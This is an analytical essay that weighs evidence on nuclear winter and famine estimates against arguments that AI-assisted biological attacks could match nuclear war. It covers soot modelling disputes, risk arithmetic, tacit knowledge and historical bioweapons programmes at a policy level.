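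The table gives the lowest death tolls that Xia and colleagues found without trade, and their models leave out several things that could raise the tolls. After a war, farmers might lack fuel and fertiliser, and stronger ultraviolet light might damage their crops. The crop model also leaves out killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects, and it assumes unlimited water for irrigation.

But the assumption that trade stops raises the death tolls a great deal, especially in the smaller wars. In the 5 Tg scenario, the world has 13.5% more food calories than in 2010, because people eat some of the animal feed. Even so, 255 million people starve, because they live in countries that cannot grow enough food and can no longer import it. Xia and colleagues also calculate that if trade had stopped in 2010 without a war, countries could have fed only 94.8% of the world's people, leaving about 350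 million without enough food.

Even with 47 Tg of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally worldwide, wasted none and ate all the crops that now go to animals. So most of the 2.5 billion deaths in that row result from how people distribute food after the war. At 150 Tg, even with half the animal feed going to people and no household waste, the average person would have less than half the calories needed to survive, so sharing food equally would starve everybody.

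### A war in eastern Europe

Most research on smaller nuclear wars has focused on India and Pakistan. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a war near the border between Ukraine and Russia. The simulation assumes that the war puts 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, according to a Spanish press report by Piacente, *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*.

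In the first year the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 °C on average, but Russia cools by about 5 °C and the United States by about 4 °C. Rain and snow over mid-latitude farmland decrease by about 40%. The belt of heavy rain around the equator moves two to six degrees south, which delays the climate's recovery. The effects last about six years, according to *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, a statement from the researchers' university, the University of Exeter.

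Ranjithkumar and colleagues used the UK Earth System Model, while Xia and colleagues used an American one. Agreement between separately built models would be better evidence than many runs of the same model. Ranjithkumar and colleagues assumed 5 Tg of soot, as earlier researchers had, which makes their results easy to compare. But because they chose that amount, their simulation can test what soot would do in the stratosphere, not whether a war would put 5 Tg of it there.

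They also tracked the radioactive material that clings to soot and found that about 40% of the long-lived material comes down in the Southern Hemisphere, so people there would not escape fallout entirely. This does not mean that fallout would kill everyone there, as it does in *On the Beach*, because the most intense radiation fades in the first weeks and the share that travels south is not a measure of the dose people would receive.

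The location of a nuclear war may matter as much as its size. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found that smoke from a small war in the tropics could destroy more ozone than smoke from a large war elsewhere.

### The Los Alamos dispute

Scientists at American weapons laboratories have doubted nuclear winter from the beginning. The most prominent of them in the 1980s was Edward Teller, who had earlier helped dismiss the fear that a bomb would ignite the air. Ross notes that Teller did not directly contradict the prediction of cooling, but argued that too much was uncertain to know how a war would change the climate. Teller also called Sagan a "propagandizer". Further studies in that decade predicted less cooling than the most extreme earlier estimates, but still found that a war between the superpowers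 would be catastrophic for the climate.

The dispute resumed in 2018, when Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war that Robock and Toon had studied, in which India and Pakistan each use 50 small warheads. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg in the earlier work. But most of the soot never rose above the weather, so rain soon removed it, and the team found no nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 Tg of soot high in the atmosphere, the cooling was similar to Robock and Toon's result. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about L, the share of soot that rises above the rain.

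Robock and colleagues objected in 2019 that Reisner's team had modelled its fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (2026), Jehn adds that the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, so independent researchers cannot reproduce the results. Reisner's team has criticised the assumptions of Robock's group as too pessimistic.

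Wildfires offer some evidence that smoke can rise as the Rutgers and Colorado groups expect. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where the Sun heated it, and it rose higher and stayed for months. Xia and colleagues say this makes them more confident in their simulations. But those fires put at most 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, and the smallest war in their table would put 250 times that much there. The fires also don't show how much smoke a burning city would send up.

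Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, because builders now use other materials and follow stricter fire standards. Rubble may burn less completely than standing buildings, and a very large fire can run short of oxygen. According to Jehn, estimates of how much soot cities would produce range from too little to cause a nuclear winter to enough to make one certain.

Ross explains the split mainly by who employs the scientists. Most of the warnings have come from universities and civilian agencies, and most of the doubts from the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because nuclear winter would weaken the case for being able to strike first. He also complains that the weapons scientists, who have far greater resources, do not work with their civilian colleagues. He does not regard the civilian scientists as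 politically neutral either.

This is a good reason to want the Los Alamos code published, but it does not show that Reisner's result is wrong. The warnings also have a weakness. Jehn points out that they come from a small number of researchers and that many of the studies rely on the same climate data. Papers on crops, fish and famine that all assume the same soot do not independently confirm that the soot would be there.

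### Whether people would adapt

Other researchers accept the soot estimates but dispute how many people would starve. Jehn works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that studies how to feed people after such a catastrophe. He describes a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues, who concluded that many of the famine deaths, and potentially all of them, could be prevented even in a severe nuclear winter if countries kept trading and changed their food production quickly and on a large scale.

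The methods include moving crops to warmer regions, growing them in greenhouses, farming seaweed and making protein from single-celled organisms in tanks. Jehn writes that nothing in physics or current technology would stop humanity from producing enough food this way. The difficulty would be expanding production and distributing the food in time. The world stores enough food for about nine months, and Xia and colleagues doubt that people could make all these changes soon enough to help in the second year.

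Trade also seems unlikely to continue. During the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments restricted exports to protect their own people. A nuclear war would give them a far stronger reason to do so, and Jehn cites research that finds severe disruption to the food trade even after smaller nuclear wars. He says there are no clear ideas for how countries could keep trading and cooperating afterwards. ALLFED exists to promote preparation, but Jehn acknowledges that almost nobody has studied the political side.

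Xia and colleagues estimate five billion deaths if countries close their borders and people change little about how they produce food. The much lower toll from Rivers and colleagues is an estimate of what people could achieve if they cooperated. The real toll would probably fall between the two, but nobody has good evidence about where. The gap between the estimates shows that governments could save a very large number of lives by preparing before a war.

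### The National Academies' review

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to assess the chain of effects from nuclear explosions to social consequences. The committee offered four scenarios for future research: a major exchange of 2,000 warheads, a moderate one of 400, a regional war of 150 and a single explosion. It assumed countries would use about half their stockpiles, since each would keep some warheads to deter others. It also asked for future scenarios to include a realistic mix of urban and other targets.

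Xia's largest war is much bigger than any of these. Its 4,400 warheads are more than all nine nuclear states have deployed, and all of them hit urban targets. If the 2,000 warheads in the Academies' largest scenario each produced as much soot as the average warhead in Xia's war, the total would be about 68 Tg. It would be lower if some of them hit silos and remote bases instead. But 68 Tg is still more than the 47 Tg from the largest India-Pakistan war, which leaves 2.5 billion people without food on Xia's assumptions. A smaller and more realistic war could therefore still cause a famine of unprecedented scale.

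The committee gives no death toll because it did no modelling of its own and did not connect its scenarios to particular outcomes. Its instructions also excluded radioactive fallout, so even a complete answer to its questions would leave out part of the harm.

Its central finding is that uncertainty accumulates along the chain. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so an error about fuel becomes an error about soot, then about sunlight, and finally about food. Suppose that each of the six factors in the soot equation could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all six were too high, the estimate would be 64 times the true amount of soot. Some errors would normally cancel out, and if they are independent, a typical combined error is a factor of 2 to the power of √6, or about 5.5. With an estimate of 150 Tg, the true amount could then easily be 27 Tg, even before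 accounting for uncertainty about crops and trade.

The National Academies consider climate simulations relatively robust, but have much less confidence in predictions of how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. This fits the dispute with Los Alamos, in which both sides got similar cooling when they simulated the same soot at the same height.

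None of this makes nuclear winter unlikely. If a full-scale war had a one-in-five chance of causing the famine in Xia's worst case, the expected number of deaths from hunger would be over a billion, about three times the number from the explosions. Critics who stress uncertainty sometimes write as if the burden of proof lay entirely on those who predict a famine. That is a reasonable standard for accepting a scientific claim but a poor one for planning a war, because a risk this large matters even if it is unproven.

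Scientists also know little about what would happen in later decades. The oceans could stay cooler long after the soot had gone, and the National Academies mention that more ice could reflect more sunlight and keep the Earth cold for a long time. Jehn notes that most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years. Judging whether a nuclear winter would be existential would require knowing much more about this later period, because people who could survive ten bad years might not survive a hundred.

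### Cascading failures

Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) that a nuclear war could harm distant countries even if little soot rose. He points out that modern systems for food, water, energy, trade, finance and government depend closely on one another and are built for efficiency rather than to withstand shocks. Even a "limited" nuclear exchange could make food prices soar and water and power systems collapse, and it might overwhelm governments when people needed them most.

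Research on particular systems shows how such failures could spread. Jehn expects industrial production to plummet in countries that warheads hit, leaving farmers elsewhere short of fertiliser and pesticides. These shortages could cut food production by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from the cold. He also describes a recent study of water pipes. The ground would freeze deeper after a nuclear war, which would probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Researchers had previously studied drinking water after a nuclear war without examining this threat, so they may well have missed others.

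Cascading failures are the most direct route from a nuclear war to civilisational collapse. They also weaken the hopeful view that people could adapt. Building greenhouses and protein factories would require electricity, machinery, shipping and working governments, and a cascade would take these away. A country might have the technology to feed itself through a nuclear winter but fail to do so because its power grid was down.

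It is much harder to tell how likely such a collapse is. The argument shows how one failure could cause another, but not how far the failures would spread before people stopped them. The National Academies note that connections between countries could help as well as harm, since undamaged regions could send food and equipment to damaged ones. Ritchie's case shows that blast and soot do not account for all the danger, but it does not show that civilisation would fall everywhere.

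### What would narrow the dispute

Some of the uncertainty persists because nobody has made fairly ordinary measurements. Toon suggests using satellite data on the type and volume of buildings to improve estimates of how much fuel cities contain. Researchers could burn buildings and analyse the smoke, which nobody has yet done, and use aircraft to study how smoke from wildfires rises. These measurements would help estimate F, E and L in the soot equation. The Los Alamos group and its critics disagree most about L.

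Nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, so crops need testing too. Jehn reports that researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED have begun growing plants under such conditions in closed chambers, and he recommends field trials next.

The National Academies ask US agencies to support model comparisons like those that climate scientists use to study global warming. Different teams would simulate the same war with their own models and see where the results diverged. Fires, smoke, climate, crops and society would each have a separate comparison, and the results of each would set the range of values to test in the next. If two teams still disagreed about the famine after starting from the same soot, the cause would have to be in the later steps. The comparisons would also show whether other teams got the same result as Los Alamos when they simulated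 the same city. But no federal agency had set up a research programme by October 2026, according to Toon, who says they have avoided doing so for 40 years.

Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that 144 states voted in a United Nations committee to create a panel of 21 experts, the first of its kind since 1989. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, China voted in favour, and the United States and the remaining nuclear states abstained. The Secretary-General appointed the members in July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*.

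The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war was still at work in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), and must report to the General Assembly in 2027. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists what the panel must examine, from the first days after a war to the decades that follow. The list includes agriculture, the global economy and radioactive fallout, which the National Academies had to leave out.

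## The view that AI-enabled biological misuse could match nuclear war

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war can begin only if someone who controls some of those weapons decides to use them. Several writers think a biological attack could do comparable harm with no government involved, and that AI makes such an attack more likely. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei considers how individuals and small groups might use AI to cause destruction, and he worries about biology far more than anything else. He runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is describing a danger of his own product. The economist and blogger Noah Smith goes further in a 2026 essay. He gives AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation, and he doubts that even a nuclear war would do that.

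Other parts of the case do not depend on AI. Kevin Esvelt argued in his 2021 testimony to the US Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, that any virus able to cause another pandemic is a weapon of mass destruction. Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the only working biologist among the main proponents. Annie Jacobsen, an investigative journalist, published a book-length scenario of a nuclear war and then, in 2026, one of a biological war. In *Could a Single Pathogen Bring Down Civilization?*, she ranks biological weapons as the greatest overall threat.

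### Easily made nuclear weapons

The philosophical version of the argument begins with a hypothetical nuclear bomb that anyone could build. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a drawn ball back.

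In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. Governments could have tried to confiscate the world's glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. On this account, humanity escaped mainly because bombs turned out to be hard to make, rather than because of good policy.

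Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

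He then compares two worlds in which a team of five semi-skilled people could build a weapon in a year. If the weapon is a single nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

This shows what would follow if such an agent existed and a small team could make it, but it gives no evidence for either condition. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for "devastation" is also well below existential catastrophe: the death of 15% of the world's people (1.23 billion today) or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. One could therefore accept his argument and still expect humanity to recover.

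### The premises

Four claims about the real world connect this thought experiment to AI misuse:

- A disease spreads itself, so the size of an attacker's arsenal does not limit the harm.
- The work requires no scarce material comparable to enriched uranium or plutonium.
- The threat of retaliation does little to deter the likeliest attackers.
- AI could give the necessary skill to people who already have the motive.

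A country needs roughly twice as many warheads to destroy twice as many cities, whereas an outbreak grows by passing from person to person. If every infected person infected two others, a single case would lead to more than eight billion after 33 rounds. Real outbreaks slow down long before that, as people become immune or avoid one another, but the calculation shows how a small outbreak can become a catastrophe. Esvelt points out that COVID-19 spread from a single place and killed more people than any nuclear weapon has.

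Amodei sees a basic advantage for the attacker because defences, unlike a pathogen, do not spread by themselves. People have to detect the outbreak, develop vaccines or treatments and deliver them to billions of others. Smith makes the same point in answer to those who expect AI to save everyone by designing a vaccine. Even if AI designed one within hours, people would still have to distribute the doses and persuade the public to take them, which took months with COVID-19. Amodei accepts that better technology could eventually favour the defender.

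Nuclear winter weakens the contrast, because soot would also harm people far from any target. But producing that much soot would take many burning cities, and therefore many warheads.

Governments can count and guard uranium and plutonium. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Esvelt credits international cooperation of this kind with keeping nuclear devices out of terrorists' hands. Biology has no equivalent material to guard. Jacobsen adds that national militaries control nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, while people could develop a biological weapon outside any chain of command.

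A would-be biological attacker needs no scarce material, but on Esvelt's account lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, as lack of uranium is for a would-be bomb-maker. He told Congress in 2021 that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic weapon, though he expected thousands of people to gain it in the near future. A year later he still thought that key knowledge was missing. Knowledge is harder to guard than uranium because anyone who has it can copy it freely. AI matters so much to the argument because a system that can explain and advise might supply the missing expertise, whereas it could not supply uranium.

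**Deterrence.** Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to strike back at. In Gingrich 360's *What Happens When a Biological Threat Escapes the Lab?*, the politician Newt Gingrich says that when a country launches a ballistic missile, others know where it came from. Jacobsen agrees, and calls biology "much more uncertain and complex". People still dispute how COVID-19 began, for example. A determined individual can also stay hidden for a long time. Amodei gives the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whom the FBI took nearly 20 years to catch, although he used bombs, not disease.

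States would find it harder to stay anonymous. A pandemic kills indiscriminately, so a government that used one would have to protect its own people first. Esvelt thinks foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice a mass vaccination, and that an outbreak that spared one nation would implicate it. He concludes that pandemic weapons are of little use to powerful states, although he acknowledges that the Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme. This weakens the comparison with nuclear war, because the actors with the most money and the best scientists have the least reason to attack.

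The prospect of being identified may not deter other attackers. Esvelt sorts possible adversaries into four groups: powerful nations, rogue states, extremists who would want a pandemic weapon in order to make threats, and "zealots" who want mass death for its own sake. As rough orders of magnitude, he counts fewer than 25 powerful nations and rogue states combined, more than 1,000 extremists, and more than 1,000 zealots. He thinks deterrence can work against the nations and rogue states, can partly work against the extremists, and cannot work against the zealots. If he is right about the zealots' motives, identifying them after an attack would bring justice, but the threat of it would not have prevented the attack.

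Very few people want to kill at random on a huge scale, though Esvelt thinks people who want to destroy humanity are more common than one might think, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that interviewed him. Amodei argues that we have also been safe because those people usually lack the ability. Someone able to cause a pandemic today would probably have a doctorate, self-discipline, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner an expert's abilities.

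Amodei thinks the best reply is that the people AI would help most may never use it for a biological attack. They may lack the patience for months of work or fear infecting themselves, and disease may not suit the military fantasies that attract many violent people. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and one exception is enough. Still, he would bet that an attack won't come as soon as one becomes widely possible.

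Reasoning about motives cannot settle whether AI can make a novice into an expert, which has to be tested in trials. Biologists have often told Smith that the real danger comes from experienced researchers, not angry teenagers. If they are right, AI would add far fewer potential attackers than Amodei fears, though it might make some existing ones more dangerous.

### The arithmetic of many actors

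The argument depends heavily on numbers of people, and a short formula shows why. Suppose that N people or groups could attack, and that each has the same small chance, p, of doing so in a given year. The chance that one of them does not attack is 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them attacks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one attack is

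1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten actors, about the number of nuclear states, each have a 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one attacks is about 1% a year. If a million actors each have a one-in-a-million chance, it is about 63%. The risk is higher with the larger group because it has 100,000 times as many members, while each is only a thousand times less likely to attack.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p for either group. If the chance for each of the million were one in a billion, the yearly chance of an attack would be only 0.1%, a tenth of the figure for the ten actors. A large population alone therefore doesn't make an attack likely. Bostrom supports the premise about motives by arguing that people are so diverse that, for almost any reckless or self-defeating act, some fraction of them would choose it. That is plausible, but the likelihood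 of an attack depends on how small the fraction is.

In terms of the formula, Amodei's worry is that AI could increase both N and the average p. Esvelt expected in 2022 that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to cause a pandemic on their own. If there were 20,000 of them, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the yearly risk of an attack would be 2%. If AI gave the same ability to a million others, who were ten times as likely to attack because they had less to lose, the expected number of attacks would be about ten a year, and at least one would be almost certain.

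The 63% figure is the annual chance of at least one attempt, not of a catastrophe. If only one attempt in a hundred caused a worldwide outbreak, the annual chance of such an outbreak with the original million actors would be about 1%, the same as the chance that one of the ten actors attacks. Most outbreaks might also be far less deadly than a nuclear war.

The calculation also assumes that attacks are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose that a single safeguard protects everyone and has an even chance of holding for the whole year. If it holds, nobody can attack. If it fails, each of the million actors has a two-in-a-million chance of attacking. The average chance for each actor is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attack falls to about 43%, because the attacks cluster in the years when the safeguard fails. Imitation would cause clustering too. Bostrom notes that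 after one person had used one of his easy nuclear bombs, the idea would be familiar everywhere. This could make later attacks much more likely, though not the first.

### Easier, as deadly, or existential

People who compare the two dangers often treat three different claims as one: that a biological attack is easier than nuclear war, that it could kill as many people, and that it could be existential. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

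The claim that a biological attack is easier than a nuclear one depends on the premises about materials and skill, but doesn't cover how many people would die. Amodei, Esvelt and Jacobsen all make it, and it is the best supported of the three claims if it means that more people could acquire the means to attack. But the nine nuclear states already have their weapons, and for them a nuclear war requires only a decision. In Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels about AI* (2026), Jacobsen says that the threshold for entry is extremely low and that biological war is "therefore" more likely. That does not follow without some estimate of how often people with each kind of weapon would choose to attack.

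Her ranking is also weaker evidence about AI misuse than it first appears, because her book leaves AI out and its scenario starts with a laboratory accident. She told Mother Jones that accidents are a much greater threat than deliberate attacks, because the world has about 3,600 high-containment laboratories and far fewer terrorist organisations. She thinks AI makes matters worse, and GZERO Media suggested, when introducing another interview with her in September 2026, that it could let people bypass years of specialised training. But most of the biological danger she describes would remain even if nobody misused AI.

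The premise about spread matters most to the claim that biological misuse could be as deadly as nuclear war, but it is not sufficient. The disease would also have to kill a large share of the people it infected before defences could stop it. None of the four premises establishes that it would.

The comparison also depends on whether a pandemic is measured against a nuclear weapon or a nuclear war. Esvelt compares it with a single weapon, and on that basis he is clearly right. He lists five pandemics since 1889 that each killed more than a million people, while the Hiroshima bomb killed about 140,000. But in the worst war that Xia and colleagues studied, the explosions alone kill 360 million people, and 5.34 billion are left without food. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be about 70 times as deadly as the Hiroshima bomb, but less than 3% as deadly as the explosions in that war.

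Amodei expects a major attack could cause deaths "in the millions or more". That would easily justify strong precautions, and ten million deaths would be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard, but his estimate does not equate AI misuse with a full-scale nuclear war. Jacobsen comes closer to equating biological and nuclear risks. She told Mother Jones about a US Defense Department document that lists nuclear weapons as the most destructive and, to her surprise, biological weapons as a close second. She believes a scientist could cause a "near extinction-level event" even without AI.

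Smith makes the boldest comparison. In his scenario, a teenager with a grievance uses an AI system to cause a pandemic. Treatments arrive in time for only 5% of humanity, another 5% are naturally resistant, and the remaining 90% die. With today's population, that would leave 820 million survivors, about half as many as if one person in five survived the worst nuclear famine. Smith says he has not heard even a halfway convincing reason to think this far-fetched. But he chose these death rates for a story and did not derive them from a model. The premises about materials, deterrence and skill could all be true without any disease coming close to a 90% death rate.

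A catastrophe is existential if everyone dies or the survivors never recover. Smith writes that a tenth of humanity would be too few to sustain civilisation, and that within months people would be back in the Neolithic. But the world had about 800 million people in the mid-eighteenth century, and it had governments, universities and ocean trade, so a small population cannot explain the collapse by itself. The cause would have to be the sudden loss of people whose work the rest of society depends on. And if losing 90% of the population would end civilisation, losing 80% in a nuclear famine might too. Ranking the pandemic so far above nuclear war requires doubting the famine estimates or believing that collapse depends on something other than the number of survivors.

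One person in ten survives Smith's scenario, so his 10% is the chance that civilisation collapses, not that humanity goes extinct. The chance of existential catastrophe is that 10% multiplied by the chance that the survivors never recover. This gives 5% if the chance of no recovery is one in two, and 0.5% if it is one in twenty. Smith describes the 10% as off the top of his head and gives no period for it, so it is best read as a measure of how worried he is.

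Esvelt argues that societies would collapse if the people who supply food, water and power became unable or unwilling to work. This would not require nearly everyone to die, because fear could keep many of those workers at home even if the disease killed only a minority. The collapse would resemble the cascading failures that Ritchie expects after a nuclear war, and in both cases it is hard to know where the failures would stop. Esvelt does not think such a collapse is inevitable "or even especially likely". He says the same of a large nuclear exchange, and argues that the world cannot tolerate even a tiny chance of either.

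Amodei and Jacobsen raise the possibility of complete extinction only when discussing "mirror life", a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life. Existing organisms might be unable to break it down, and Amodei thinks that in the worst case it could destroy all life on Earth. He adds that scientists are very unsure whether anyone could create it and what it would do, and that speeding up its creation would take far more capable AI than existed when he wrote. The claim that AI misuse could kill everyone therefore depends on an organism nobody has made, unlike the claim that it could kill millions, which requires only a pandemic of a kind that has happened before.

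## The view that the biological comparison is overstated

Armed forces have tested nuclear weapons more than 2,000 times and keep over 2,000 warheads on high alert. Nobody is known to have a biological weapon that could end civilisation, and nobody knows whether anyone could make one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, warn that advanced biological weapons could threaten human existence, but note that no existing disease combines the worst features of all known diseases. Sceptics conclude that comparing AI misuse with nuclear war means comparing a hypothetical weapon with an existing arsenal.

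This contrast is strongest for the explosions, since tests and two destroyed cities show what a warhead can do. The much higher estimates of deaths from nuclear famine depend on models of fire, smoke and trade that nobody can test at full scale. If a civilisation-ending pandemic should be discounted because it has never happened, so should much of the estimated death toll from nuclear famine.

### What past programmes and attacks achieved

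Governments have had decades to develop and use biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list eleven countries that ran offensive programmes at some point between 1915 and 1994, and count 18 occasions between 1915 and 2000 on which a state used or may have used such a weapon. In Japan's war against China, biological attacks on towns caused an average of 330 casualties each. One of them started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, about a fifth of the death toll at Hiroshima.

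The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme. According to Ord, the programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories at its height, reportedly built up more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague, and had accidents that caused lethal outbreaks. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, complains that Ord describes the programme's size but not how far it fell short of its goals. He quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a war, or even a battle, though the expert added that outsiders do not fully know what the programme did.

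However, a disease that nobody can control might kill millions even though it is a poor battlefield weapon. The Soviet record is therefore better evidence that biological weapons have little military use than that they could not cause a catastrophe.

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, also failed when it tried to make a weapon from anthrax, even though it had several thousand members, including people with advanced skills in chemistry and biology. The cult was willing to kill, and its chemical attacks killed 22 people and injured thousands. Millett and Snyder-Beattie believe it sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction, but Thorstad argues that research on the cult clearly shows otherwise.

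The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on a review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, in which only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so these cases provide little evidence about contagious diseases. Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who has served on a biological advisory board in an EU country, overlooked this in a comment on Thorstad's essay. He argued that the Soviet Union needed tons of material because an attack without a large delivery system could never be more than a regional incident. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, replied that Laas had left out contagion.

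### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that written instructions do not convey. A person could memorise a surgical manual and still be unable to operate. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes knowing how to carry out an experiment, work out what has gone wrong, and even move one's hands. Wiblin, who interviewed the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange for 80,000 Hours, calls the argument from tacit knowledge probably the most intelligent and reasonable response to fears about AI and biology.

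Sceptics think skill is a bigger obstacle than information because much of the information is already in textbooks or online. If they are right, a chatbot that explains a textbook more clearly gives a novice more of what was already available, and the novice would still need months or years of practice, usually alongside someone experienced.

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. She found that AI researchers focus on how AI could help an attacker, while practitioners focus on the difficulties most likely to stop one. She also reports two experts' rough estimates of how many Americans have the skills and facilities to make a dangerous virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many including industry. Michael Montague of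 the Quantum Biology Institute put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one part of the work is and whether colleagues would notice.

This difference matters a great deal when adding up the risk from many actors. If each capable person had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, 30,000 of them would create a yearly risk of about 3%, but 50 would create a risk of only 0.005%. Both experts know the work well, so the 600-fold gap between their estimates suggests that nobody has a good measure of how much protection tacit knowledge provides.

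AI may be able to supply some tacit knowledge. An experienced colleague helps a beginner partly by looking at a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong, and a system that can interpret images might do some of this too. Researchers built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether AI can help with such practical problems. Olvera herself accepts that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs.

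### Why so few people try

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He answered that most people do not want to commit it, and "they're busy". The few people who do want to commit it rarely have the expertise, as Amodei also argues. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

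Even people willing to kill for a cause have good reasons not to choose a biological weapon. Olvera points out that an attacker cannot aim a virus or decide when it will spread, and that it could infect the attacker's own side. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, gun, chemical weapon or cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI makes these attacks easier too, so Olvera thinks it has not yet given attackers much reason to switch to biological weapons.

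Thorstad applies similar reasoning to governments. Ord suggests that a state might try to deter its enemies by developing a pathogen that threatens all of humanity. Thorstad replies that nuclear weapons already provide a much more targeted deterrent, so Ord needs to explain why a state would want a worse one.

The argument from motive is persuasive about governments and groups with political aims, but it does not apply to Esvelt's "zealots", who would not mind that a disease kills indiscriminately. Olvera warns that economic upheaval could give more people such motives.

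It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from tacit knowledge. If thousands of biologists could already cause a pandemic but choose not to, their restraint protects everyone else, and people who later gained the same ability might not share it. Suppose 30,000 Americans have the skill, one American in a million has the motive, and the two are unrelated. The expected number of Americans with both is 0.03. If AI gave the skill to 1% of Americans, or about 3.4 million people, without changing anyone's motives, the expected number would rise to 3.4.

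### The Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the yearly chance that biological weapons or dangerous research would cause an existential catastrophe. They began with an informal survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that such answers are probably highly subjective and unreliable, so they also made calculations from other data.

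Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the existential risk from research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. They started with a study for the US government, which estimated a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American laboratories doing this work would start a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which according to the study was about as serious a risk as accidents, and multiplied by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

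Their other calculations use a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they take the chance that an attack kills at least x people to be

P(x) = x^(−0.5).

One attack in ten would therefore kill at least 100 people, and one in a hundred at least 10,000. If the pattern holds for the largest attacks, about one in 71,000 would kill more than five billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks that large would eventually lead to extinction.

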